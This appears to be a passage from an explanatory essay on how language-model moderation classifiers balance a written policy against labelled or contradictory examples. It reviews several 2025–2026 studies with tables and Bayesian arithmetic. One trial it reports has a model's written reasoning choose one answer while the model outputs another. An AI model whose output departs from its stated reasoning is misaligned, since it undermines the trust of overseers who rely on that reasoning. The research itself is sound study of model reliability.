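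If a company trains its classifier on past moderation decisions, as Meta does, and later changes the policy text, the model may keep applying the old policy. Mishra and colleagues did not vary the codebook during training, though, so their models could learn to label without relying on it. A model that OpenAI trained to apply whatever policy an operator supplies may behave differently.

### Retrieved examples and nearest-neighbour voting

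Many classifiers use different examples for each input. The operator stores thousands of labelled items, and the software adds a few that resemble the input to the prompt. To find these retrieved examples, Mishra and colleagues used a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They put the 8 most similar items in the prompt for manifestos, 10 for protests and 20 for the Pakistani reports.

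An operator could also classify the input from these neighbours without any language model. Nearest-neighbour voting finds the k stored items most similar to the input and returns the label that most of them carry:

ŷ = the label y with the largest number of neighbours i (from 1 to k) for which yᵢ = y.

If two labels tie, Mishra and colleagues choose the one whose neighbours have the higher total similarity to the input. The method uses no rule text and ignores what the label names mean, so it shows how much of a classifier's success the retrieved labels alone could explain.

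One input from the manifesto data is the sentence "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit." Its eight neighbours, from most to least similar, have these labels:

1. ECONOMIC_GROWTH_POSITIVE
2. LABOUR_GROUPS_POSITIVE
3. EQUALITY_POSITIVE
4. MARKET_REGULATION
5. EQUALITY_POSITIVE
6. CIVIC_MINDEDNESS_POSITIVE
7. CIVIC_MINDEDNESS_POSITIVE
8. WELFARE_POSITIVE

Equality and civic-mindedness have two votes each. The equality examples are more similar to the input, so the vote returns EQUALITY_POSITIVE. The human coders chose MARKET_REGULATION. Mistral-7B, which had the definitions as well as the eight examples, output ECONOMIC_GROWTH_POSITIVE, the label of the most similar example.

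The next table compares voting with the two main models across the test sets. Scores are F1, weighted by category size, and all labels and definitions are in their original places.

| Model and collection | Definitions only | Examples only | Definitions and examples | Neighbour vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, manifestos | 0.404 | 0.555 | 0.551 | 0.515 |
| Mistral-7B, protests | 0.658 | 0.710 | 0.677 | 0.649 |
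| Mistral-7B, Pakistan | 0.548 | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.760 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, manifestos | 0.485 | 0.610 | 0.570 | 0.515 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, protests | 0.652 | 0.685 | 0.639 | 0.649 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Pakistan | 0.704 | 0.805 | 0.806 | 0.760 |

Adding examples to Mistral-7B's definitions raised its score on the manifestos by 0.147. The vote alone scored 0.111 higher than the definitions, or 75 percent of that gain. On the Pakistani reports, the vote recovered 93 percent of the gain. With the development sets included, it recovered 74 to 93 percent across the two collections. Mishra and colleagues left out the protests because the gain there was too small for a stable ratio.

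The comparison shows that a large gain from retrieved examples is poor evidence that a model has understood the policy better. It does not prove that the language model counts votes internally, since two methods can reach similar scores in different ways. The language model was most useful when the neighbours disagreed. In the quarter of manifesto sentences where the two leading labels had the closest support, Mistral-7B was right 47.6 percent of the time and the neighbours' vote 28.9 percent. When all the neighbours had the same label, the vote was more accurate, at 93.8 percent against 83.1 percent for Mistral-7B.

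The nearest examples outperformed randomly chosen ones in every comparison. In nearly all cases, they also outperformed a design that retrieved two examples for every category, even though for manifestos that design used 98 examples instead of 8. Part of the gain came from retrieving sentences from the same manifesto as the input. When Mishra and colleagues excluded those sentences, Mistral-7B's score fell from 0.551 to 0.483.

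In the table, adding definitions to the examples hardly ever improved the score. Definitions were more useful for rare categories. When Mishra and colleagues gave every protest category equal weight, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.480 with definitions alone and 0.411 with definitions and examples. Examples could not help much with the DEMONSTRATION category, because 88 percent of its articles in the development set had no retrieved neighbours with that label.

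### One report in six conditions

To test conflicts between definitions and examples, Mishra and colleagues then swapped the labels of two categories in each collection, either in the definitions, in the examples or in both. They swapped PROTEST and RALLY for the American articles, WELFARE_POSITIVE and ENVIRONMENTALISM_POSITIVE for the manifestos, and ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM for Pakistan. They kept the retrieved texts and their order the same, so any difference between two prompts with the same definitions came from the example labels.

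Suppose a Pakistani report describes gunmen killing a politician outside his home, and the human coders labelled it ASSASSINATION. The retrieved examples are mostly reports of similar killings. Swapping the definitions puts the definition of an assassination under the name TERRORISM, while swapping the examples' labels marks the similar killings as TERRORISM. In every case, the ordinary meaning of the names favours ASSASSINATION.

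The table shows this report under each of the six conditions. The last two columns give each model's F1 on the whole Pakistani test set, scored against the answer in the third column.

| Definitions support | Examples support | Counted as correct | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSASSINATION | ASSASSINATION | ASSASSINATION | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| TERRORISM | (no examples) | TERRORISM | 0.245 | 0.562 |
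| (no definitions) | TERRORISM | ASSASSINATION | 0.407 | 0.402 |
| TERRORISM | ASSASSINATION | TERRORISM | 0.370 | 0.392 |
| ASSASSINATION | TERRORISM | ASSASSINATION | 0.455 | 0.430 |
| TERRORISM | TERRORISM | TERRORISM | 0.739 | 0.793 |

Only about half of the Pakistani reports belong to the exchanged pair, and the other half have the same correct answer in every row. A model that normally scores 0.8 would therefore still score about 0.4 if it got every assassination and act of terrorism wrong.

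With swapped definitions and no examples, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.562, against 0.704 with a correct codebook. It would have scored around 0.34 if it had ignored the swap, so it seems to have followed the new definitions in more than half of the cases where they mattered, much better than when every definition had moved. When Mishra and colleagues added examples with the original labels, the score fell to 0.392, about what we would expect if the model had stopped following the new definitions altogether.

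The reverse conflict, with correct definitions and swapped example labels, had a similar outcome. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.430, so the example labels usually prevailed over the definitions and the ordinary meaning of the names combined. When the definitions and examples both used the swapped labels, the score rose to 0.793, close to the normal 0.806. The model had little difficulty using TERRORISM to mean assassination when the examples did too.

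The examples had less effect in the other two collections. Mishra and colleagues took the documents that a model had given either label of the pair, swapped the two labels in the examples, and counted how many answers changed to the other label. The table gives the percentages for the test sets.

| Model and collection | Exchanged examples only | Exchanged examples with correct codebook |
|---|---|---|
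| Mistral-7B, manifestos | 45 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B, protests | 64 | 44 |
| Mistral-7B, Pakistan | 70 | 65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, manifestos | 71 | 9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, protests | 69 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Pakistan | 89 | 79 |

A correct codebook almost cancelled the effect of the exchanged examples for Llama-3.3-70B on the manifestos, but did very little to offset it on the Pakistani reports. One possible reason is that the Pakistani neighbours were more uniform: on average, 76 percent of them had the same label, compared with 53 percent for the manifestos, so the exchanged examples were stronger evidence against the codebook. The label names may also matter. Welfare and environmentalism are hard to confuse, but a political killing can plausibly be both an assassination and an act of terrorism.

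A codebook lists the label names as well as defining them. Mishra and colleagues tested prompts with the list but no definitions. For Llama-3.3-70B on the protest articles, exchanging the examples lowered F1 by 0.314 with neither the list nor definitions, by 0.095 with the list alone, and by 0.072 with the full codebook, so most of the protection came with the list. Across the two models and three collections, replacing the list with the full codebook changed the score under exchanged examples by no more than 0.048, and in one case lowered it. The opening instruction also changed, from asking the model to read the labelled examples to asking it to read the valid labels or the definitions, so the wording may have contributed.

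Mishra and colleagues also replaced the familiar label names with plain identifiers in the condition where exchanged definitions competed with original examples. On the protest articles, Mistral-7B's agreement with the definitions rose from an F1 of 0.221 to 0.480, which is consistent with the earlier finding. On the Pakistani reports it rose only from 0.370 to 0.400, which suggests that the examples were the main obstacle there.

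The researchers also moved every label in a codebook instead of just two. When the prompt kept the original examples, Mistral-7B's agreement with the moved definitions was close to zero (0.021 to 0.025). Agreement rose to 0.485 on manifestos, 0.497 on protests and 0.704 on Pakistan once the examples also used the new labels. An operator who rewrites a rule but keeps the old examples may therefore see little change in the classifier's decisions.

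### Models and conflicts outside the test

All the models in these experiments are open-weight, and the newest is Llama-3.3-70B. Mishra and colleagues ran the retrieval experiments at reduced numerical precision, instructed the models to return only a label, and limited each response to 30 tokens. None of the models could reason at length before answering. A reasoning model might identify the conflict between the definition and the examples and determine which to follow, or it might generate a justification for copying the nearest example. No one appears to have published the same test on current commercial frontier models.

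Exchanging the labels also creates an unusual kind of conflict. A careful human coder who found the definition of assassination under the name TERRORISM might suspect a printing error and keep using the ordinary names, especially if past decisions did the same. Some of what the audit counts as a failure to follow definitions could therefore be a reasonable response to a strange document. Mishra and colleagues present the exchanged codebooks as a diagnostic tool and do not propose using them in practice.

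The conflict between an operator's examples and rules is usually smaller. The fitness company's sore-knee example only makes it unclear where one boundary lies, and does not swap FLAG and ALLOW. Mishra and colleagues state that their experiments do not show how models respond to a single mislabelled example or to ambiguous wording in a definition.

### One wrong label among correct ones

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied the effect of a single wrong example, using puzzles rather than policy classification. In one task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to infer which from solved sums. A prompt might give 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, and then ask for 6 ? 3. The third example uses subtraction and the others use addition, so the answer consistent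 with most of the examples is 9. In the other task, the model learns the meanings of invented words, and one example gives a word the wrong colour.

The researchers chose tasks that a model cannot do from its training alone. Without examples, the four models got 32 to 42 percent of the sums right, which is close to chance, and 3 to 8 percent of the invented words. With four to eight correct examples, most scored above 80 percent, and Qwen3-4B was nearly perfect.

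A single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy fell even when the prompt also contained seven correct examples, and the size of the loss depended on where the wrong example appeared. The new errors mostly followed the wrong example. When a wrong sum turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, the new answer matched the operation in that sum 81 percent of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71 percent for Llama-3.2-3B.

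Reasoning did not remove the problem. Jiao and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, and the prompts asked all the models to think step by step. These are small models, with at most 8 billion weights, so the result does not show how a large reasoning model would behave.

Jiao and colleagues trained simple detectors on the models' internal activity. With one wrong example in the prompt, both the correct operation and the wrong one were detectable in the middle stages of processing, and one clearly dominated only near the end. The researchers then switched off a few attention heads, the components that control how much each earlier part of the prompt affects the next word. Switching off eight heads that were especially sensitive to the wrong example improved Llama-3.2-3B's performance by a relative 11 percent, while switching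 off eight random heads made it slightly worse.

Unlike these puzzles, a policy prompt has a written rule. If a puzzle stated that the question mark means addition, a model could recognise the odd sum as a mistake. The fitness company's rule helps less because its wording does not settle the knee question. The prompt also has only two examples, so there is no majority of labels to suggest that the doubtful one is wrong.

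## What shifts the balance between rule and examples

Adding examples, moving them, or asking for a different form of answer can change how much weight a model gives the written rule relative to examples that contradict it. Models differ greatly in how they respond to these changes.

### The number of contrary examples

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) measured how long 13 models keep following an instruction as examples contradicting it accumulate. In the simplest version, a user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then insert earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered "EU", ask a new question, and record which word the model gives. They tested 12 numbers of contrary exchanges, from 1 to 50, with 35 sets of questions for each. Five conditions used a fixed answer like this, and in eight others the model had to do something with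 each question, such as translate it into Russian when all the earlier replies were in French.

The table shows seven of the models. Each average covers all 12 exchange counts tested, and the half point is the lowest of those counts at which the model followed the instruction half the time or less.

| Model | Fixed answers, average | Half point | Tasks, average | Half point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
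| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | none up to 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

With fixed answers, nine of the 13 models had reached their half point by the third contrary exchange. The fixed-answer averages had no significant correlation with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, so general ability does not explain the differences between models. Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for why the Llama models took so many more exchanges than the others to reach their half point.

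The figures for individual models are approximate because the May 2026 version of the paper is not fully consistent. GPT-5.2's fixed-answer average is 10 percent in the main results but 17 percent in a comparison with the reasoning version. According to the text, six models are still above 50 percent after three contrary exchanges, but the half points are consistent with at most four.

A model has better reason to follow a labelled example quoted inside a policy than a fabricated assistant turn. In a labelled example, the operator states the right answer, usually in the same message as the rule. A fabricated turn looks like the assistant's own past behaviour, and in this experiment it looks like a mistake, because the user had asked for something else. The experiment applies most directly to operators who format their examples as a conversation, with each sample input as a user message and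 each label as the assistant's reply.

How the model understands the earlier turns seems to matter. In a smaller experiment, Camassa and Shiller told six models in advance that the researchers would write some of the assistant's answers and that the model should still follow the instruction afterwards. Five models then followed it more often. Gemma-3 12B's compliance rate, for example, rose from 14 to 54 percent. Llama 3.3's fell from 100 to 52 percent, which the researchers attribute to noise because they ran only 15 trials for each number of turns. But so large a fall is hard to attribute to chance in a model that had not failed before.

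### An additive model

A simple calculation shows how a rule can hold against a few examples and then give way. Suppose the rule text supports one label and n examples support another. The log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities, might then be

log [P(examples' label) / P(rule's label)] = −R + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where R is the weight of the rule and each w is the weight of one example. If the rule is worth 3 units and each contrary example 0.6, the two sides balance at five examples. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a policy prompt.

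| Contrary examples | Log-odds | Probability of the rule's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 95% |
| 1 | −2.4 | 92% |
| 3 | −1.2 | 77% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 5% |

The first example lowers the probability by three points, while each example near the balance lowers it by about 14. An operator who adds examples one at a time might see almost no effect from the first and a large one from the fourth. In the fitness company's prompt, the sore-knee example alone would leave a 92 percent chance that the model flags a question about a sore ankle. The half point depends only on the ratio of R to w, so a rule with a weight of 6 and examples with a weight of 1.2 would also balance at five, but the change from one label to the other would be more abrupt.

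The examples should not all have the same weight. An example that resembles the input is more relevant and should count for more, but examples that resemble one another should count for less. Suppose one employee at the fitness company writes five examples in an afternoon, about a sore knee, ankle, hip, shin and heel, and labels them all ALLOW. If the employee has misunderstood the policy, all five are probably wrong, so together they are little better evidence than the first. In terms of probability, the weight of the second example is

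w₂ = log [P(example 2 | example 1, examples are right) / P(example 2 | example 1, rule is right)]

If the ankle label is easy to predict from the knee label whichever side is right, the two probabilities are nearly equal and w₂ is close to zero.

A correction from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of this effect. If ρ is the correlation between examples, n examples are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the employee's five examples are worth 1.7 independent ones, so they contribute 1.0 unit instead of 3. Even a thousand would be worth just under two independent examples, or 1.2 units, and would not outweigh the rule.

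### Bayesian accounts of in-context learning

The additive model resembles published accounts that treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference. On this view, a model learns many possible tasks or "concepts" in training, and the examples in a prompt change how probable each one is. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* turns the idea into a formula that researchers can fit to a model's answers. Without the paper's separate term for direct changes to a model's internal activity, it is

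log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b is the model's initial log-odds in favour of the behaviour they show, and γ sets the strength of the evidence. The exponent makes later examples count for less. If α is 0, every example has the same weight and the formula is the additive model with b = −R and γ = w. With b = −3 and γ = 0.6, the balance is at 5 examples when α is 0, about 10 when α is 0.3, and 25 when α is 0.5.

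The researchers tested the formula on five datasets in which the examples show an assistant with an unusual personality or outlook, such as narcissism or moral nihilism. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities on held-out data. The formula also fitted a task with swapped sentiment labels, which is closer to policy classification.

Applying the formula to a policy prompt is an extrapolation. In these experiments the resistance to the examples came from the model's training, whereas in a policy prompt R comes mostly from a written rule. All the examples also agreed with one another, so the experiments did not test a mix of examples that support the rule and examples that contradict it. The discount for later examples depends only on their number, so five near-copies would have the same weight as five very different cases. The formula also covers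 only a choice between two known behaviours and does not estimate where an unstated boundary lies.

### One sentence against a rule

In some prompts, a single contrary example is enough to shift the balance. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and measured how it would complete sentences such as "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". Averaged over 870 pairings of 30 words, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word (here "letter") from about 0 to 59 percent and lowered the probability of the ordinary word (here "mouse") from 18 to 2 percent.

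The researchers then placed one more sentence between the instruction and the test. Its effect depended on how it used the words:

- "The letter eats crumbs" uses "letter" as the instruction requires. Sentences of this kind changed almost nothing.
- "The mouse eats crumbs" still calls the animal a mouse. After such a sentence, the model went back to preferring "mouse".
- A sentence about posting a mouse would show the opposite substitution, "mouse" for "letter". This kind also reversed the preference.
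- A sentence about an ordinary letter weakened the effect of the instruction but did not reverse it.

The added sentences had little effect when the prompt contained no redefinition. Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model interprets the instruction in light of the later usage. But an additive model could produce much the same pattern. Without the redefinition, "mouse" was already far more probable than "letter", so more evidence for "mouse" could hardly change the result. Comparing log-odds instead of probabilities would show whether the added sentences have a different weight when a redefinition comes first.

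The redefinition had made "letter" about 30 times as likely as "mouse", a difference of 3.4 units, yet one ordinary sentence overcame it. Part of this effect may be repetition, since a word becomes more likely after it has just appeared. The experiment also covers only one model, which answered without reasoning. It measures which word the model produces, although the instruction was about how to interpret a word.

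### The form of the answer

Most of the models in Camassa and Shiller's study followed instructions more often when they had to carry out a task than when they had to repeat a fixed answer. Unlike repeating a fixed answer, carrying out a task requires the model to use the content of the question and produces long, varied replies. Policy classification has only the first feature, because the model must read the input but then gives a short label that it has given many times before.

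Camassa and Shiller tested this combination in three models. The models were told to classify each question as "science" or "humanities" and answer with that one word, but the earlier replies all said "economics", which was never correct. In two other conditions, the models were told to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a random animal or a geographical topic, while the earlier replies were about the other subject. The table gives the average share of answers that followed the instruction.

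| Condition | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer (USA or EU) | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classification | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Sentences about an animal | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Sentences about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Tasks | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Classification gave results close to those for fixed answers in all three models. Gemma reached its half point at three contrary exchanges and GPT-5.2 at two. The free-text conditions did much better on average even though the model ignored the question, so Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied output, rather than engagement with the input, protects an instruction. They suggest that attention heads that copy repeated text have more influence when every earlier answer is the same word, but they did not examine the models' internal activity.

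The conclusion is based on two models. Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern, following the instruction more often in classification than in either free-text condition. For an operator, the safest reading is that short labels alone do not make a classifier robust, and that some models follow the rule anyway.

These results also show that models may not discount repetition as a careful reader would. In a run of fifty identical answers, the later ones add little information, but identical answers had more effect on Gemma and GPT-5.2 than varied ones did. The examples in a policy prompt necessarily repeat a few labels, but a real set of contrary examples would usually contain more than one, whereas the experiment repeated a single wrong word whatever the question.

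### Placement and role in the prompt

Chat models receive text in messages with different roles. The operator normally writes the system message, and the customer's text arrives in a user message. Developers intend system messages to take priority, but a system message also usually comes first and reads like a policy, so it is hard to tell whether a model responds to its role, position or style.

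In *Position, Role or Label?*, published in October, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated the effects of an instruction's order, its role and the label naming its source. They wrote 1,080 scenarios in which two or more instructions conflict, for example by asking for different capitalisation of the same field name, and varied these three factors while keeping the wording the same. The study covers 14 open-weight models and almost 1.9 million replies. The percentages below are calculated only from replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

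Order mattered most within a single message. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first 72 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When the instructions were in separate messages, that fell to 23 to 63 percent. OpenAI's template for policy prompts puts the rule text before the examples in one message, so the rule would have the favoured position if examples behave like instructions. Laddha and colleagues did not test whether they do, since their scenarios contained only instructions.

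Putting an instruction in the system role protected it less than operators might expect. When an operator's line at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, the Qwen 3 models followed the operator's line 6 to 17 percent of the time and the Qwen 3.5 models 12 to 42 percent. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model followed it 63 percent of the time and the larger one 76 percent. OpenAI trained these models to rank the operator's message above the user's, but the models also use a different chat format, so training may not be the only reason for the higher rates.

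When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the operator's line did 6 to 49 points worse in the system message than as labelled text in a user message, for every model. This did not happen in the scenarios about output format, which are closer to labelling, and the system role raised the operator's share there by 11 to 14 points in the gpt-oss models.

An operator can also move the examples without moving the rule. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, gave ten open models the same five examples at the start or end of either the system message or the user message. On a task of sorting news articles by topic, moving the examples changed up to 45.5 percent of the predictions of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Models tended to do worst when the examples came after the question. The start of the system message was best on average, but on the news task,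 Llama 3 with 70 billion weights did best with the examples at the end of the system message.

Larger models were generally less sensitive to where the examples appeared in the prompt. On a task like e-SNLI, moving the examples from the user message to the start of the system message changed over 20 percent of the 3-billion-weight Llama 3 model's answers, but fewer than 10 percent of the 70-billion-weight model's. The examples in this study agreed with the task, so the results do not show whether position would lead a model to follow examples over a rule that contradicts them.

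### Agreement with the model's training

Jiao and colleagues distinguish conflicts within the prompt from conflicts between the prompt and what a model learned in training. A policy prompt can involve both. In the additive model, training would add another term to the sum, with a sign that depends on whether it supports the rule or the examples.

Camassa and Shiller tested the effect by swapping the instruction and the contrary pattern. In one condition the user asked for "I love being helpful" after earlier replies had said "I hate being helpful", and in the other the two sentences were swapped. Averaged over all models, the models followed the friendly instruction 32 percent of the time and the hostile one 18 percent. They followed an instruction to state that the earth is round 33 percent of the time, and one to state that it is flat 23 percent.

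Almost all of the effect came from a few models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the friendly and true instructions 87 percent of the time and the hostile and false ones 6 percent of the time, so its average of 49 percent describes neither case. Llama 3.3 had a gap of one point. Swapping the sentences also exaggerates the difference, because the training supports the instruction in one condition and the earlier replies in the other.

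The effect was less consistent across models when they had to work the attitude into a full reply. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to express a liking for being helpful 48 points more often than the opposite instruction, but Kimi K2 followed it 51 points less often, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no difference. So knowing what a developer trained a model to value is not enough to predict which instructions the model will follow.

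The closest case in moderation is the adult website in Anthropic's guide, whose rule permits explicit posts that Claude may flag anyway. If that website's prompt also contained a few outdated examples that flagged explicit posts, those examples would match the model's training. They might outweigh the rule more easily than the same number of examples that went against the training. This is a prediction, because Camassa and Shiller did not test moderation rules.

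### Reasoning before the answer

Camassa and Shiller compared two models with and without reasoning. The table gives the average share of answers that followed the instruction.

| Model | Fixed answers | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 64% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Hermes-4 70B, reasoning | 68% | 60% |

The gains from reasoning are large, though the exact size of one is uncertain because GPT-5.2's first figure is inconsistent. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 never reached a half point within 50 contrary exchanges. Hermes-4 reached it at 31 exchanges with fixed answers and 22 with tasks, whereas without reasoning it took one exchange in both cases.

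Hermes-4's written reasoning shows two kinds of failure. In one trial, the instruction was to answer "USA", but eight earlier replies said "EU". The reasoning identified the conflict, treated the earlier replies as a mistake, and concluded that the response should be "USA", but the model then output "EU".

In another trial, the instruction called for Russian translations, but 43 earlier replies were in French. Hermes-4 wavered at length, decided that the instruction was probably a mistake, and answered in French. In this case the answer did follow from the reasoning. Somebody who accepts 43 French translations without complaint may well want French. Reasoning can thus lead a model to treat the examples as better evidence of what the operator wants than the rule.

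Asking models to reflect briefly had mixed effects. When Camassa and Shiller asked models to predict, before answering, whether they would follow the instruction, GPT-5.2's fixed-answer rate rose from 10 to 33 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 41 to 14 percent. The models usually predicted that they would follow the pattern, and this may have encouraged some of them to do so.

Laddha and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from reasoning when the prompt did not say which instruction should take priority. With reasoning, four of the five Qwen 3 models followed the operator's line more often, while five of the seven Qwen 3.5 models followed it less often, though few of these decreases held up when the researchers split the scenarios in half. Reasoning helped more when every instruction had a priority number and the prompt said that lower numbers take priority. In that setup,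 the largest Qwen 3.5 model chose correctly 95 percent of the time with reasoning and 76 percent without it.

At most 2.9 percent of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned a conflict or hedged, according to the researchers' count of key phrases. A classifier that returns only a label would give the operator even less warning.

### Rules and examples inside the model

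The additive model treats the rule and the examples as separate contributions. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) partly addressed whether anything inside a language model corresponds to this separation. They compared prompts that state a task, such as "Map a country to its capital city", with prompts that show it through pairs such as Japan and Tokyo.

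Their method looks for a "function vector", a pattern of internal activity that makes a model perform a particular task. The researchers first record the average output of each attention head on prompts where the model succeeds. They then insert each average while the model processes an uninformative prompt, such as one with shuffled labels, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. Finally, they add up the averages from the 20 heads with the largest effect. If the method works, adding the resulting vector to the model's activity makes it name capitals even though nothing in the prompt calls for them.

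The method worked for both instructions and examples. In the best models, vectors taken from instructions raised accuracy from below 20 percent to above 50 percent on prompts with no instruction or examples. But instructions and examples relied mostly on different attention heads. Their top 20 heads had only 7 in common in the models with 3 billion weights and 4 in those with 8 billion. The separation is only partial, because heads found with instructions were also useful for building vectors from examples, more so than heads found with examples were for building vectors from instructions.

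Adding both vectors usually improved accuracy more than adding either one, which is consistent with the two sources contributing separately. However, adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some cases, so part of the gain may come from a stronger intervention. The instructions and examples always described the same task, so the experiment does not show what happens inside a model when they disagree. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may have missed a common representation.

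The stage of training mattered more for instructions than for examples. In 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, vectors from examples worked at every stage, even before any instruction tuning. Vectors from instructions became more effective after training on sample answers and again after training on people's preferences between answers, but a final stage of reinforcement learning added little. Camassa and Shiller found a similar pattern in a later, larger OLMo model. Preference training raised the share of answers that followed the instruction from 4 to 11 percent with fixed answers and from 4 to 22 percent with tasks, and reinforcement learning raised neither share further.

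## When examples imply a boundary the rule does not state

Examples can change a classifier's decisions even when every one of them agrees with the rule text. Suppose the fitness company keeps its rule, "Flag any request for medical advice", but replaces its examples with three new ones:

- "How much ibuprofen can I take?": FLAG
- "Can I take two antihistamines before a race?": FLAG
- "Is it safe to double my dose of painkillers?": FLAG

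All three examples are requests for medical advice about drug doses. A customer then asks, "Does this rash look infected?" The correct label is FLAG if the company wants to flag every medical question (the broad reading), but ALLOW if by "medical advice" it means only advice about how much medicine to take (the narrow reading). The rule text strongly favours the broad reading but never defines "medical advice", and the examples fit both readings.

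### Many boundaries fit the same examples

Children face the same problem when they learn words. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) describe a child who hears an adult call a Dalmatian a "dog". The word could mean all dogs, all mammals, all Dalmatians, all spotted things, or all dogs except Labradors. Hearing more Dalmatians called "dogs" would not rule out any of these meanings.

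A few labelled examples fit many different boundaries. Suppose we describe each message to the fitness chatbot by five yes-or-no features, such as whether it mentions a drug, a symptom or an injury. That makes 32 kinds of message and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to divide them between FLAG and ALLOW. Each labelled example of a new kind halves the number of boundaries that fit, so three examples leave about 537 million. After 31, two boundaries still fit, and they differ only in the label for the remaining kind.

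People can infer a boundary from a few examples because they prefer some boundaries to others, and they largely share these preferences. *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* describes an experiment in which participants saw the numbers 16, 23, 19 and 20 and rated how likely other numbers were to belong with them. The ratings fell below 0.5 for numbers more than about 2 or 3 below 16 or above 23. Many complicated rules also fit those four numbers, but all the participants generalised in much the same way. In a policy prompt, these preferences come partly from the rule text and partly from the model's training.

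Some examples narrow down the possible rules much more than others. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), a study of in-context learning, includes a task where the model should capitalise words. The example "Jupiter: Jupiter" also fits a rule to copy the word unchanged, whereas "indigo: Indigo" fits only capitalisation.

### The size principle

Bayesian generalisation is a way to calculate how much a set of examples should change a reader's view of the boundary. Each hypothesis h is a possible set of messages that the company wants to flag. The reader starts with a prior probability P(h), which here comes mainly from the rule text, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

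P(h | examples) = P(examples | h) × P(h) / P(examples)

The probability that a new message deserves FLAG is then the sum of P(h | examples) over every hypothesis h that includes the message. A question about the dose of another drug is in both the broad and the narrow set, so it is certain to deserve FLAG, while the rash question is only in the broad set, so its probability is P(broad | examples).

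The term P(examples | h) depends on how the company picked its examples. If it drew them at random from all the messages it wants to flag, and h contains |h| equally common messages, each example has probability 1/|h| and n examples have probability (1/|h|)ⁿ. By this size principle, a smaller set that still contains all the examples gains support over a larger one, and its advantage grows exponentially with n. *Learning Words in Space and Time*, by Spencer, Perone and colleagues, quotes Xu and Tenenbaum's explanation of the intuition, which uses the invented word "fep". If "fep" meant any dog, it would be a suspicious coincidence for a learner's first four randomly sampled feps to all be Dalmatians.

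Suppose that questions about drug doses make up 10 percent of all requests for medical advice, and that the rule text gives the broad reading a prior probability of 99 percent. On the narrow reading, three random examples are certain to be about doses. On the broad reading, the probability is 0.1³, or 0.001. The narrow reading now has a probability of

(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

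The table shows how the probability of the narrow reading changes with the number of dose examples. The last column gives the probability under the assumption that the company chose those examples because customers had complained about dose questions.

| Dose examples | Random choice | Choice based on complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 1% |
| 3 | 91% | 1% |
| 4 | 99% | 1% |

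If the examples were chosen at random, a reader who sees all three should think there is a 9 percent chance that the company wants to flag the rash question, down from 99 percent with the rule text alone. In the additive log-odds model, the rule adds 4.6 units and each dose example subtracts 2.3.

The size principle describes how a reader should generalise, but people only partly follow it. Xu and Tenenbaum report that three experiments with adults and children supported their Bayesian account. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2014) challenge that account for young children in *Non-Bayesian noun generalization in 3- to 5-year-old children*. The size principle may also apply less straightforwardly when a prompt has examples of several labels. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* that the leading models of sorting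 items into categories make different predictions from the leading models of extending a single category.

### How the operator chose the examples

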